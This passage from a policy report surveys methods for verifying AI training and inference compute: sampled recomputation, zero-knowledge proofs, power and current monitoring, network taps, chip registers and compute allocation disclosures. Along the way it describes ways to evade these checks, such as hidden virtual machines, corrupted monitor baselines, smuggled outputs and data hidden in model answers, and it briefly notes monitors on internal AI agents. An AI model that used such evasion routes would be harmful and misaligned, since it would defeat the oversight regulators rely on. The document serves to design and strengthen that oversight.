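Hardware designed for verification could avoid some of these problems, but it would take years to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations securely would need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to become widespread. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom verification chips in general to take six to ten years, and they give this as a reason to look for methods that work with existing chips.

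### Repeating a sample of the work

A developer could instead keep a record like Shavit's training transcripts, detailed enough for someone else to repeat any part of the run. Ansari traces this idea to Jia and colleagues, who called it proof-of-learning. To check one stretch, the verifier loads a saved copy of the weights, trains on the data listed for that stretch, and compares the result with the next saved copy.

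Nobody could afford to repeat a whole frontier run, so the verifier picks steps at random. The arithmetic is the same as for Shavit's chip inspections. If a share f of the recorded steps is false, the chance that k independent checks catch at least one false step is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f = 1% and k = 300, the chance is about 95%. It doesn't depend on the length of the run. In a run of a million steps, 300 steps are 0.03% of the work.

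| Share of steps that are false | Chance that 300 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.99% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The method works well against a developer that has to falsify a lot, for instance because it used a different dataset or model design throughout from the one it declared, but badly against a short violation. If a developer slipped prohibited biological data into 100 of a million training steps, 300 checks would have a 3% chance of finding it.

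The calculation also assumes that the developer cannot predict the sample. The developer has to publish a hash of each saved copy during the run, before the verifier chooses which steps to check. Otherwise it could wait for the choice and then prepare a convincing record of just those steps.

The 0.03% figure leaves out storage, which makes the checks more demanding. By Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figures, one copy of the weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 is about 810 gigabytes. Saving a copy at each of a million steps would take 810,000 terabytes. Saving one every thousand steps would take only 810 terabytes, but checking a step would then mean replaying the run from the last saved copy, on average about 500 steps earlier. The 300 checks would take up to 15% as much computation as the original run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep every copy from the last 100 steps, about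 81 terabytes, and have the verifier choose among recent steps while training continues.

### Why an honest repeat can give a different answer

Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 0.004 to 1.00 gets 1.00. If it adds another 0.004, it still has 1.00. If it first adds the two small numbers, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. An AI chip adds huge numbers of values in parallel, in an order that depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Two runs with the same code and data can therefore give slightly different weights, and the differences carry over into later steps. Aguirre and Millet concluded that nobody could validate a model's record by retraining the model.

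One remedy is to force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed the training of a seven-billion-weight model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. The slowdown could be much greater for the largest models, where several chips share the work of a single layer. The available settings that fix the order of exchanges between chips reduce bandwidth by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing special software to avoid this loss.

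The verifier could also accept small differences. *TOPLOC* does this for inference, the running of a finished model. The provider stores a fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (short pieces of text), and a checker recalculates those values and compares them with the fingerprint. In tests, the method caught every unauthorised change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms, even when the provider and checker used different types of chip. Training is harder to check this way because rounding differences accumulate from step to step, so a verifier would do better to compare single steps than long stretches.

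Accepting small differences can let false steps pass. If each check detected a false step only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78% chance, instead of 95%, of catching a developer who falsified 1% of the steps.

Whoever repeats the work also needs the weights and the data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit suggested doing the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Ansari classes these record-based methods, like TEEs, as needing research and development. Shavit left the design of a provably secure protocol to future work.

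### Proving a model's answers

A zero-knowledge proof would let a verifier check a computation without repeating it or seeing its secret inputs. Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for large models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention one system that took about an hour to produce a proof for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights, and a later one that took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion.

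Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a much faster method, which Anthropic developed with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It is intended partly for checking compliance with pacing rules. In the prototype, FlashProve, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the provider to one exact set of weights. For each request, the provider can then produce a proof that the committed model generated the reply.

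Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment took about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 proved about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 17 seconds. Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary serving, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the weights were compressed to 4 bits and that FlashProve could handle at most 1,024 tokens in one request.

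At that rate, no provider would prove every reply, since a service running on 1,000 chips would need about 72,000 more. But FlashProve produces its proofs after the fact, so a regulator could ask for proofs of a random sample of past replies. Proving 300 replies of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 about 47 minutes. If the provider had used a different model for 1% of its replies, a sample of that size would have a 95% chance of revealing it, by the same formula as before. The regulator would need its own copies of the replies, or hashes published earlier, so that the provider couldn't alter replies after learning which ones were in the sample.

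FlashProve also does not prove the exact computation that a commercial service performs. Proof systems need exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas AI chips use rounded decimals. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the two computations can give different results in long replies, or when the model gives two words nearly equal probability. An honest provider might then be unable to prove a reply that it generated with the committed model.

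Song, an independent researcher, proposes to leave the service unchanged, record its intermediate values, and prove a random sample of the operations behind each reply, with an allowance for rounding. This takes less work but gives a weaker check. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving about 6.6 times. Song produced a full proof only for models much smaller than Maverick. The proof for one with 600 million weights took 450 seconds.

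Neither system shows which chips did the work. Song states that the proof is about having a valid record of the computation, not "which GPU executed what". This affects one use that Razzaq says Anthropic has in mind, in which a regulator would confirm that particular hardware is serving users and not training. A developer could answer users with one part of a cluster, provide a proof for every answer, and use the rest of the cluster for training. The regulator would also need to know how many answers the whole cluster could have produced in that time.

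The proofs also depend on software that could contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that one version of the verifier accepts only the statements it should. Pogorelec reports that the team still does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, and someone has to compare them by hand.

### Proving a training run

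Training is much harder to prove than inference. A run can have millions of steps, and each one changes the weights after a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust them. Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project an overhead of 2% to 10%.

The gap is so large mainly because they would prove only a small random sample. Their scheme has five stages:

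1. The developer publishes c, the combined hash of the procedure, the data and the starting weights.
2. The auditor picks random items from the dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the published procedure.
3. During the run, the developer publishes hashes of selected intermediate values at every step. Devices that belong to the auditor separately hash the traffic between servers.
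4. The auditor picks a step and some random entries in its results. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and proves that those entries follow from the committed data and weights, without revealing the model.
5. Each proof also updates a running total of the operations used, which must stay below a limit that the developer declared at the start.

Checking a sample of 4,605 entries would catch an error affecting at least 1% of all entries with a probability of about 1 − 10^−20. By the paper's formula, more efficient arithmetic inside the proof reduces the computation only about elevenfold. Sampling accounts for nearly all the rest of the reduction, a factor of roughly 10,000. A developer that altered only a few entries or steps would therefore have a good chance of escaping detection, as it would with recomputation.

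The auditor's network devices are also essential because, without them, every hash would come from the developer, which could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The devices can see traffic between servers but not between chips inside the same server. Early users could instead use network cards that attest to the software running on them, but they would then have to trust a manufacturer again.

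Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project the overhead for a model the size of Llama 3.1 and a training budget of $100 million. Making the chips add in a fixed order adds 1.6% to 8.2%, a range taken from the tests on eight chips. They expect hashing to add 0.5% to 1.5%. They estimate the separate expense of producing the proofs at a fraction of a percent of the training budget. Nobody has measured any of this on a frontier run.

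The scheme covers only dense pre-training, the long initial stage of training for a model that uses all its weights for every token. It leaves out runs split between data centres. It also leaves out models like Maverick, which use a fraction of their weights for each token, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that these last two are increasingly important at the frontier. A regulator could use the scheme to check compliance with a limit on pre-training, but a developer could still make large improvements to its model in the stages the scheme doesn't cover.

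They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass for a model with at least a million weights, which they say nobody has done. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. They cite VeriLoRA, a system that proved a single fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds, but VeriLoRA adjusted only a small set of added weights and used the whole-number arithmetic that they want to avoid.

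### How the methods compare

| Method | What it can establish | Cost | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | Genuine chips loaded the approved software, which can also sign hashes of the data and weights | Low if existing chips suffice; new designs would take years | Works for single servers and small fine-tuning jobs |
| Repeating sampled steps | The sampled steps lead from one recorded set of weights to the next | 0.03% of the run with every copy saved, up to 15% with a copy every 1,000 steps, plus the cost of fixed-order arithmetic | Workable in principle; no provably secure protocol |
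| Proof of inference | The committed model produced this reply | About 72 to 94 times ordinary chip time for each reply proved | Working prototype for a model with 400 billion weights |
| Proof of pre-training | The sampled steps followed the published procedure and stayed below a compute limit | A projected 2% to 10% of the training cost, plus the proofs | Design only; 36 months to a proof of concept |

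Repeating sampled steps looks like the best of these methods for a domestic regulator in the near term. The regulator can require the developer to keep records and use fixed-order arithmetic, and its staff can do the checks inside the developer's own buildings, so the weights never leave. Rival states would be less willing to let each other's inspectors handle their weights. A zero-knowledge proof is more useful to them because the verifier sees no secrets and doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

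None of the four methods shows that the records include everything the developer ran.

### Inference alone, or training as well?

Proofs of inference are much further along than proofs of training, so some researchers want to verify inference alone. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes this as checking that monitored chips only run permitted models. Any training on those chips would be a violation, so the verifier would never have to judge whether a training run was acceptable. The AI 2040 project's verification plan recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later.

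The technical case for this order is strong. The weights of a permitted model stay fixed, and a verifier can check each reply separately, within seconds or minutes of computing. The scheme would also let developers keep serving customers during a pause. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools for checking what they do are not ready. Better tools would let them reopen, making a treaty cheaper and easier to accept.

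Lui accepts that inference-only verification is useful but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into it. It can support a complete halt to training, but not a rule that allows some training, such as a cap on operations, because it can't distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one. Under a complete halt, a developer also couldn't retrain a model to correct a safety fault unless the rules made a verifiable exception.

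Inference can also contribute to training. In reinforcement learning, a model has to generate many practice answers, which looks like ordinary serving. A developer could generate the answers on monitored chips, smuggle them out, and use them to train a model elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes recomputing outputs so strictly that less than 0.01% of the data leaving a cluster could carry a hidden message. It also proposes wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a developer would lose any newly trained weights before it could copy them. The post's author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways around such measures, unless AI greatly sped up the research. Putting the measures in place might take another year, which would give governments about two years in all to develop better verification.

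Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their proof of concept to take three. If both estimates are right, work on verifying training would have to begin well before a pause, even if inference checks are used first. Lui notes that an inference-only scheme would also need a way to account for undeclared computing.

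## Computing that nobody declared

A developer could prove every entry in its training and serving records and still leave computing out of them. Attestation from a confidential virtual machine covers only that virtual machine. The hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines, can start another one on the same computer with a different model and no monitoring. The hardware isolates the two, so the attestation from the approved one would look the same. Gloria Z calls the difference between attesting to one deployment and monitoring a whole chip "the gaping hole in this plan". This gap is the strongest objection to replacing compute inspection with attestation, because better signatures and proofs don't remove it.

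A verifier can check for hidden work on known chips by attaching instruments to them and comparing the readings with the declarations, but it has to find an undeclared data centre before it can check anything there.

### How much one per cent matters

Gloria Z gives an example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Suppose the attestations seem to account for all of them, but 1% of the capacity is doing something else. The time this hidden share needs for a training run of C operations is

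t = C / (f × n × r),

where f is the hidden share, n the number of chips and r the speed of each. For C = 10^24, that gives 10^24 / (0.01 × 10^4 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Gloria Z rounds this to 100. The figure of 10^24 is the "strict threshold" in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence.

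The calculation assumes that the chips always run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, which is more usual for training, the run would take about 290 days. The result also depends heavily on the rule's threshold. At full speed, the same hidden chips would take more than three years to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, but 1% of a data centre with 100,000 chips could reach it in 116 days. To be sure that the original data centre could not reach 10^24 operations in a year, a verifier would have to account for about 99.7% of its capacity.

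### What a power meter can rule out

Chips have built-in counters that record their activity, but the operator controls the software that reads them and so could forge the readings or replay old ones. A meter on the power cable avoids this problem if the verifier owns it and nobody can tamper with it.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a meter can exclude. The difficulty is that an arithmetic operation has no fixed energy cost. On Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, operations in one common number format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. The verifier has to accept any reading that honest work could explain. The hidden work it can't exclude is therefore at most

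C_hidden ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × C_declared + ΔE) / r_min.

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, ΔE is the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses for everything else, and r_min is the least energy a hidden operation could use. Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free.

In the worst case, the limit on undeclared computing is 1.16 times the number of operations the chip could do if it spent the whole period on declared work. This ratio can exceed 1 because chips run some number formats faster than others. The highest ratio achievable in practice may be lower, but an experiment showed that it is at least 0.41.

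The limit falls as the verifier learns more about the declared work. It drops to 0.34 if the verifier reruns that work, measures the energy itself and knows the chip's clock speed. No deployable method can yet establish the clock speed, and without it the limit stays near 1. Assuming that hidden work resembles the normal operation of a language model lowers the limit to 0.071, and a better estimate of the other energy use lowers it to 0.059. Good declarations therefore make the meter much more useful, but 0.059 is still almost six times the share in Gloria Z's example. If that limit applied to the whole data centre, which Kimpson and colleagues have not shown, a developer could hide 10^24 operations in about 20 days.

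### Recognising training from its electricity use

A verifier enforcing a limit on training may care more about what kind of work is hidden than how much. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to follow this rhythm even when it drifts, which needs only a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

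On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a main training run. The researchers also simulated operators who tried to hide their training. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise. In small-scale tests, that disguise increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger false alarms.

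Sensors on individual chips provide more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clipped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and trained a program to sort the recordings into training, inference and other computing. The program was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Training was recognisable mainly by the brief step in which the chip updates the model's weights. A regulator using this method would need physical access to the chips, and probably a continuous presence on site.

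Kimpson used a similar probe in the November 2026 study of a single chip, but treated any departure from the declared work (reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle) as suspicious. The detector was a statistical model fitted only to recordings of that work, with no examples of training. This approach suits a scheme based on declarations, because the verifier doesn't have to anticipate every kind of forbidden work.

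The study recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current over 62 runs. When tested on separate five-second windows, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of prohibited training. Kimpson also ran it continuously over a day's recordings, with an alarm whenever three of five consecutive windows looked suspicious. Those recordings contained 188 usable episodes of training hidden among declared inference. The episodes lasted from about five seconds to four minutes, and the detector caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

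The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That rate is low for one chip, but across 10,000 monitored chips it would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, far more than inspectors could follow up. The true rate is uncertain because the chip was active for only half an hour of those 8.8 hours. An alarm also does not show whether undeclared work involves AI, since the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI.

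The method depends on the reference, meaning the original recordings of declared work. If the verifier leaves out one kind of declared work, false alarms soon reveal the mistake. When idle time was missing from the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A corrupted reference is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor may afterwards treat training as normal, yet raise no alarm during declared work, just like a sound monitor. Kimpson therefore advises verifiers to witness the recording, spread it over several days, and later run known training on the chip to check that the alarm works. Even that test can miss a fault if the training it uses differs too much from what the operator is hiding. The completeness problem therefore arises again during the recording, although inspectors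 can supervise a few days much more closely than a year.

The study used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. A developer that serves many models would have to declare and record far more kinds of work.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

Most hidden computing is useful to a developer only if the results can leave the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to put a network tap, a device that copies passing data, on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. Their design, published in June, works in three steps:

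1. Equipment attached to the taps computes a hash of all the traffic in both directions and sends the verifier only the hashes. The developer stores the original data.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The developer has to supply the matching data to a closed facility.
3. The facility repeats the declared jobs to see whether they account for the traffic, and gives the verifier the result without the data.

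As with sampled training steps, the number of checks needed doesn't grow with the total amount of work.

Rival states could use this design without agreeing on a chip that both trust. The hashes travel to the verifier over an optical fibre, and a splitter, a simple part that divides the light beam, gives the developer an identical copy. The developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The verifier relies on its own hashing equipment. When the system needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the system combines the two so that neither side controls the result. The design relies on optical parts that both sides can examine instead of a manufacturer's secret key, which is the weakest point of ordinary attestation under a treaty.

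Cankaya and colleagues had not yet tested the design on hardware, but they think it could work for clusters of more than 100,000 chips and that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design requires guards and sensors to ensure that the cluster has no other connection to the outside. A model's ordinary answers could also carry hidden information out, which they consider the main unsolved problem. For a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, they estimate that up to about 40 megabits a second could leave this way, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. The taps are meant to address the removal of results from the cluster and don't directly stop or reveal hidden work inside it. The group is designing further taps to capture training traffic directly on the links between servers.

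Gloria Z suggests another check that could expose hidden work inside the cluster. The verifier has a chip run a quick calculation that uses the declared model's weights. If the chip's memory holds something else, the chip can't return the result in time.

Engineers have started to build parts of such systems. Amodo, the hardware firm that hosted the chips for both current-probe studies, is making a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. The pilot uses DiFR, which checks a model's answers while allowing for rounding differences. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after the employees' open letter of July 2026, describes the pilot but gives no results. It also reports that the startup Lucid Computing has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can attack the verification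 methods and publish its findings, including failures.

The people working on this largely agree on what to build. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by Cankaya, describes a workshop in Berkeley that about 40 of them attended. Most favoured declared workloads, checked by devices added to existing data centres and by a closed cluster that repeats the work. Cankaya calls the field tiny and short of money and skilled people, and found essentially no comparable community in China.

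### Finding chips that send no reports

Taps and probes can't monitor a data centre that the verifier doesn't know exists. The usual starting point is a chip register, in which manufacturers would record each chip's identity and first buyer, and owners would report every later transfer. Inspectors would then compare the entries with the chips they find. Jack Clark's summary of a MIRI paper on the tools needed to halt AI progress lists chip location and shipment tracking first.

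A register has to be very accurate. If it missed 1% of Shavit's hypothetical world stock of ten million chips, 100,000 would be unaccounted for. At 10^15 operations a second each, those chips could together complete a run of 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Chips sold before the register began are the hardest to include, since nobody has a full list of their owners.

Finding computing that is missing from the register requires other evidence. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that many ordinary industrial sites use as much, so the electricity supply alone doesn't identify a data centre. It recommends using power data alongside satellite and aerial images, because a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of electricity.

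Smaller sites are harder to find from above. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers a training run divided among many small sites in the United States. MIRI's draft treaty would let owners leave a cluster unregistered if it had less computing power than 16 H100s. With cooling, 16 of these chips draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 typical American households. Such a site would be easy to notice if it had its own electricity meter, because most businesses use much less power at night. Only six of the 796 buildings in one set of measurements had a large and similarly steady load.

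Utilities already do similar detection work. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at some 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

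Electricity data might not reveal a small cluster that shared a meter with a larger business, so inspectors would have to visit sites to find it. Parshall counted about 235,000 American sites large enough to hide such a cluster, and calculated how many random visits inspectors would need to make for a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years.

| Size of the training run (operations) | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year |
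|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and inspectors have to find only one. Under assumptions less favourable to the inspectors, the number of inspections needed rises to 6,748 for a run of 10^26 operations and 39,966 for a run of 10^25. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Random visits are therefore a realistic way to enforce a limit of 10^26 but a poor way to enforce MIRI's limit of 10^24.

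These figures assume that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the chips, and they exclude sites that generate electricity off the grid. They also assume that the verifier can trust the grid's data, as a domestic regulator usually can. Under a treaty, the utility may belong to the suspected government, so the other side would have to rely more on satellites, intelligence and informants.

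### What inspectors would still have to see

If attestation worked perfectly, every registered chip would report everything it had run and nobody could forge a report. Today's confidential virtual machines don't come close to this, though chips built for verification might. With perfect attestation, the verifier could detect undeclared work on known chips by comparing the reports with the register. If 10,000 chips were registered and only 9,900 reported, it would send someone to find out what had happened to the other 100. Power meters and taps would become a backup. But inspectors would still have to confirm that the register was complete and search for unregistered chips, and attestation can't help with that search.

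Until then, a data centre needs much closer supervision. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes such supervision for rival states that don't trust each other's chips. Guards or sensors would continuously monitor the area around the building, the people entering it, the equipment they touch, the cabling of the taps, and any suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors would occasionally examine a random sample of the optical parts, sensors and seals. They wouldn't have to take chips apart, because the system doesn't need a chip that both sides trust.

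Attestation and hashing mainly protect confidentiality. Without them, an inspector would have to read the developer's code and data to learn what a cluster was doing. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form. The verifier receives only hashes and answers in a pre-agreed format, such as confirmation that a sampled job used a permitted model. A visitor would still learn how many chips the developer has, where they are and how the building is wired. That information has some value to a competitor, but much less than the weights.

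The search for unregistered chips would require thousands of visits by Parshall's calculation, mostly to offices, factories and other businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Better protection of a developer's secrets would not benefit these businesses. Inspectors would have to enter their premises, even if only to check for unregistered chips.

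## From workload records to a statement of what the developer is doing

Even if inspectors had found every chip and the developer had logged every job honestly, a regulator couldn't tell from a list of several million jobs whether the developer was slowing down. The regulator would need a claim about conduct, such as "a fifth of our compute goes to making models more capable". To produce that claim, someone has to decide what each job was for and add up the compute used for each purpose.

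In November, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed a verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Under their proposal, the developer logs its jobs, classifies them, adds them up and publishes the totals. An outside auditor then checks the figures.

### One job on its way into a total

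Dean and Larsen illustrate the log with a few invented entries. In one, an employee with the username mchen ran the program train.py on the dataset web-mix-v9 as a research job. The job used 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. A GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour, so a thousand chips would have finished the job in four days.

Every entry gives the type of chip and the time of the job. The other details depend on the kind of work:

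| Kind of job | Who ran it | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | Owner | Code and datasets; the AI agent that started the job, if any; any jobs or agents that it started |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key | Model; amount of text; whether the results feed into training |
| Internal use of models | Access key | Model; amount of text; whether the results feed into training; any AI research jobs launched |
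| Monitoring | Owner | Model; amount of text; which jobs it monitors |

The developer also keeps transcripts of what people and models wrote, except where it has promised not to store them. AI agents can start work themselves, so an employee's short request might lead an agent to launch a large experiment. An auditor could follow the links between jobs to connect the request to the experiment.

In the second step, the developer converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. If one GB200 counted as 2.5 H100s, mchen's job would come to 240,000 H100-hours. Human reviewers and an AI classifier then decide whether each job was capabilities work, meaning work that makes models more capable. Training a new model on web text clearly counts. A developer with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s has 168 million H100-hours available in two weeks, so this job would add about 0.14 percentage points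 to the share of compute used for capabilities work. The developer also estimates how much of its compute was idle, including spare chips, breakdowns and new racks not yet in use.

The third step is to publish a statement, perhaps every two weeks. It includes the total but not mchen's name, code or dataset. It also explains the method and the chip conversion ratios, gives an estimated error rate, and lists any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Finally, it describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the developer did not count as capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be sampled.

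Repeated samples are more likely to catch hidden work than a single one. If capabilities work secretly took a tenth of the compute in that category, the chance that at least one such project would appear among the 30 sampled is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If it took a hundredth, the chance would be only 26%, but 26 fresh samples over a year would raise it above 99.9%. The auditor should draw the sample, since a developer could leave out projects it wanted to hide. The method also works only if someone can recognise a misclassified project from its description.

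According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, the auditor in the fourth step has to confirm both that the compute it can see follows the claimed allocation and that the developer isn't using other compute that the auditor can't see.

### What the finished statement looks like

Dean and Larsen give an example allocation for a developer that isn't pacing. In the copy of the proposal on their group's blog (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they show it next to the allocation of a developer that is pacing.

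| Use of compute | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Without pacing, nearly two-thirds of the compute goes to capabilities R&D. Another 2% both serves customers and produces training material, so 66% in total goes to making models more capable. With pacing, that total falls to 20%, and most of the freed compute goes to customers. The claim that "a fifth of our compute goes to making models more capable" describes the allocation with pacing.

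The share affects the speed of progress, though not in direct proportion. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If labour and total compute stayed the same, cutting the capabilities share from 66% to 20% would slow progress to (20/66)^0.45, or about 58%, of its previous rate. The slowdown would probably be larger, because AI agents now do some of the research labour and need compute themselves. Tadepalli also argues that less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from AI doing the research, whereas METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated 80%. Tadepalli's lower figure strengthens the case for limiting research compute.

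Larsen and Dean favour a cap of 15%. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They don't expect that year to be enough to stop AI systems from taking control, and want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting.

Developers have begun to publish figures of this kind. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Most of it went to R&D, and by the company's estimate less than a third went to serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. EconoTimes' *Anthropic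 Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the company based the 6% figure on the week of 13 to 20 July. In the example without pacing, non-capabilities work takes almost the same share of R&D compute, 4 of 68 percentage points.

These figures fall short of a VCAD. The filing gives dollar amounts, which depend on what the company pays for each chip as well as on how it uses its chips. The safety figure covers a single week, and a developer could choose a week that made it look good. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor such measures from inside the company, and expects its own figures to change if developers agree to pace.

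### Rules that never mention compute

Lifland, who also writes for the AI Futures Project, argues that nearly every pacing rule short of switching off the chips depends on verified compute allocation. Some rules limit what goes into AI development, such as computing power or research labour. Others require safeguards, and need a limit to fall back on if a developer hasn't put them in place. For example, the developer might have to stop all training above a certain size, and someone would have to check that every data centre had stopped. A developer could also break any of these rules by using compute that nobody was monitoring.

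The argument works well for an internal deployment lag, a rule that a developer's researchers may use only models that are at least, say, six months old. To check compliance, the auditor has to know which jobs were internal and which model ran in each, even though the rule itself isn't about compute. Lifland adds that the developer could get around the rule by having its newest model do research as if for an outside customer and then bringing the results back in, or by using a competitor's newest model. An auditor could find some of this in the log, but only if the log covered all the developer's compute.

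An auditor could also use workload records to check many safeguards. If a rule required another model to monitor every internal AI agent, the auditor could match each agent's jobs with the monitoring jobs linked to them. An agent with no matching monitor would be a breach. The log would not show whether the monitoring was any good, so the auditor would also need to test the monitor. The log would also have to be complete, because a developer could run unmonitored agents on hidden compute.

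The log is less useful for enforcing rules on public releases, because customers and competitors will usually notice if a developer sells a model without the required approval. It would help more with a secret release to a few customers, which is harder to spot. But a rule that only restricts releases doesn't stop the developer from building more capable models and using them internally, so it does little to pace development.

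In all these examples, the auditor needs the detailed log and a full account of the chips, and the published percentages add little. Lifland accepts that publication is less necessary than verification. Larsen and Dean are also slightly more cautious about the general claim. They consider something like VCAD "evidently needed" for limits on compute, but "highly desirable" for other limits and for safeguards.

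The percentages matter more when the rule is meant to slow research as a whole. A regulator could require approval before each large training run, but researchers would keep finding better methods while they waited. Lifland calls the result a "software overhang", a store of unused improvements that could cause a sudden jump once the regulator approved a run, or that China could steal in the meantime. Limiting experiments as well as final training runs avoids this, but it requires the regulator to know how much compute the experiments use. An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests temporarily stopping companies from improving their models by making them use all their compute to run finished ones.

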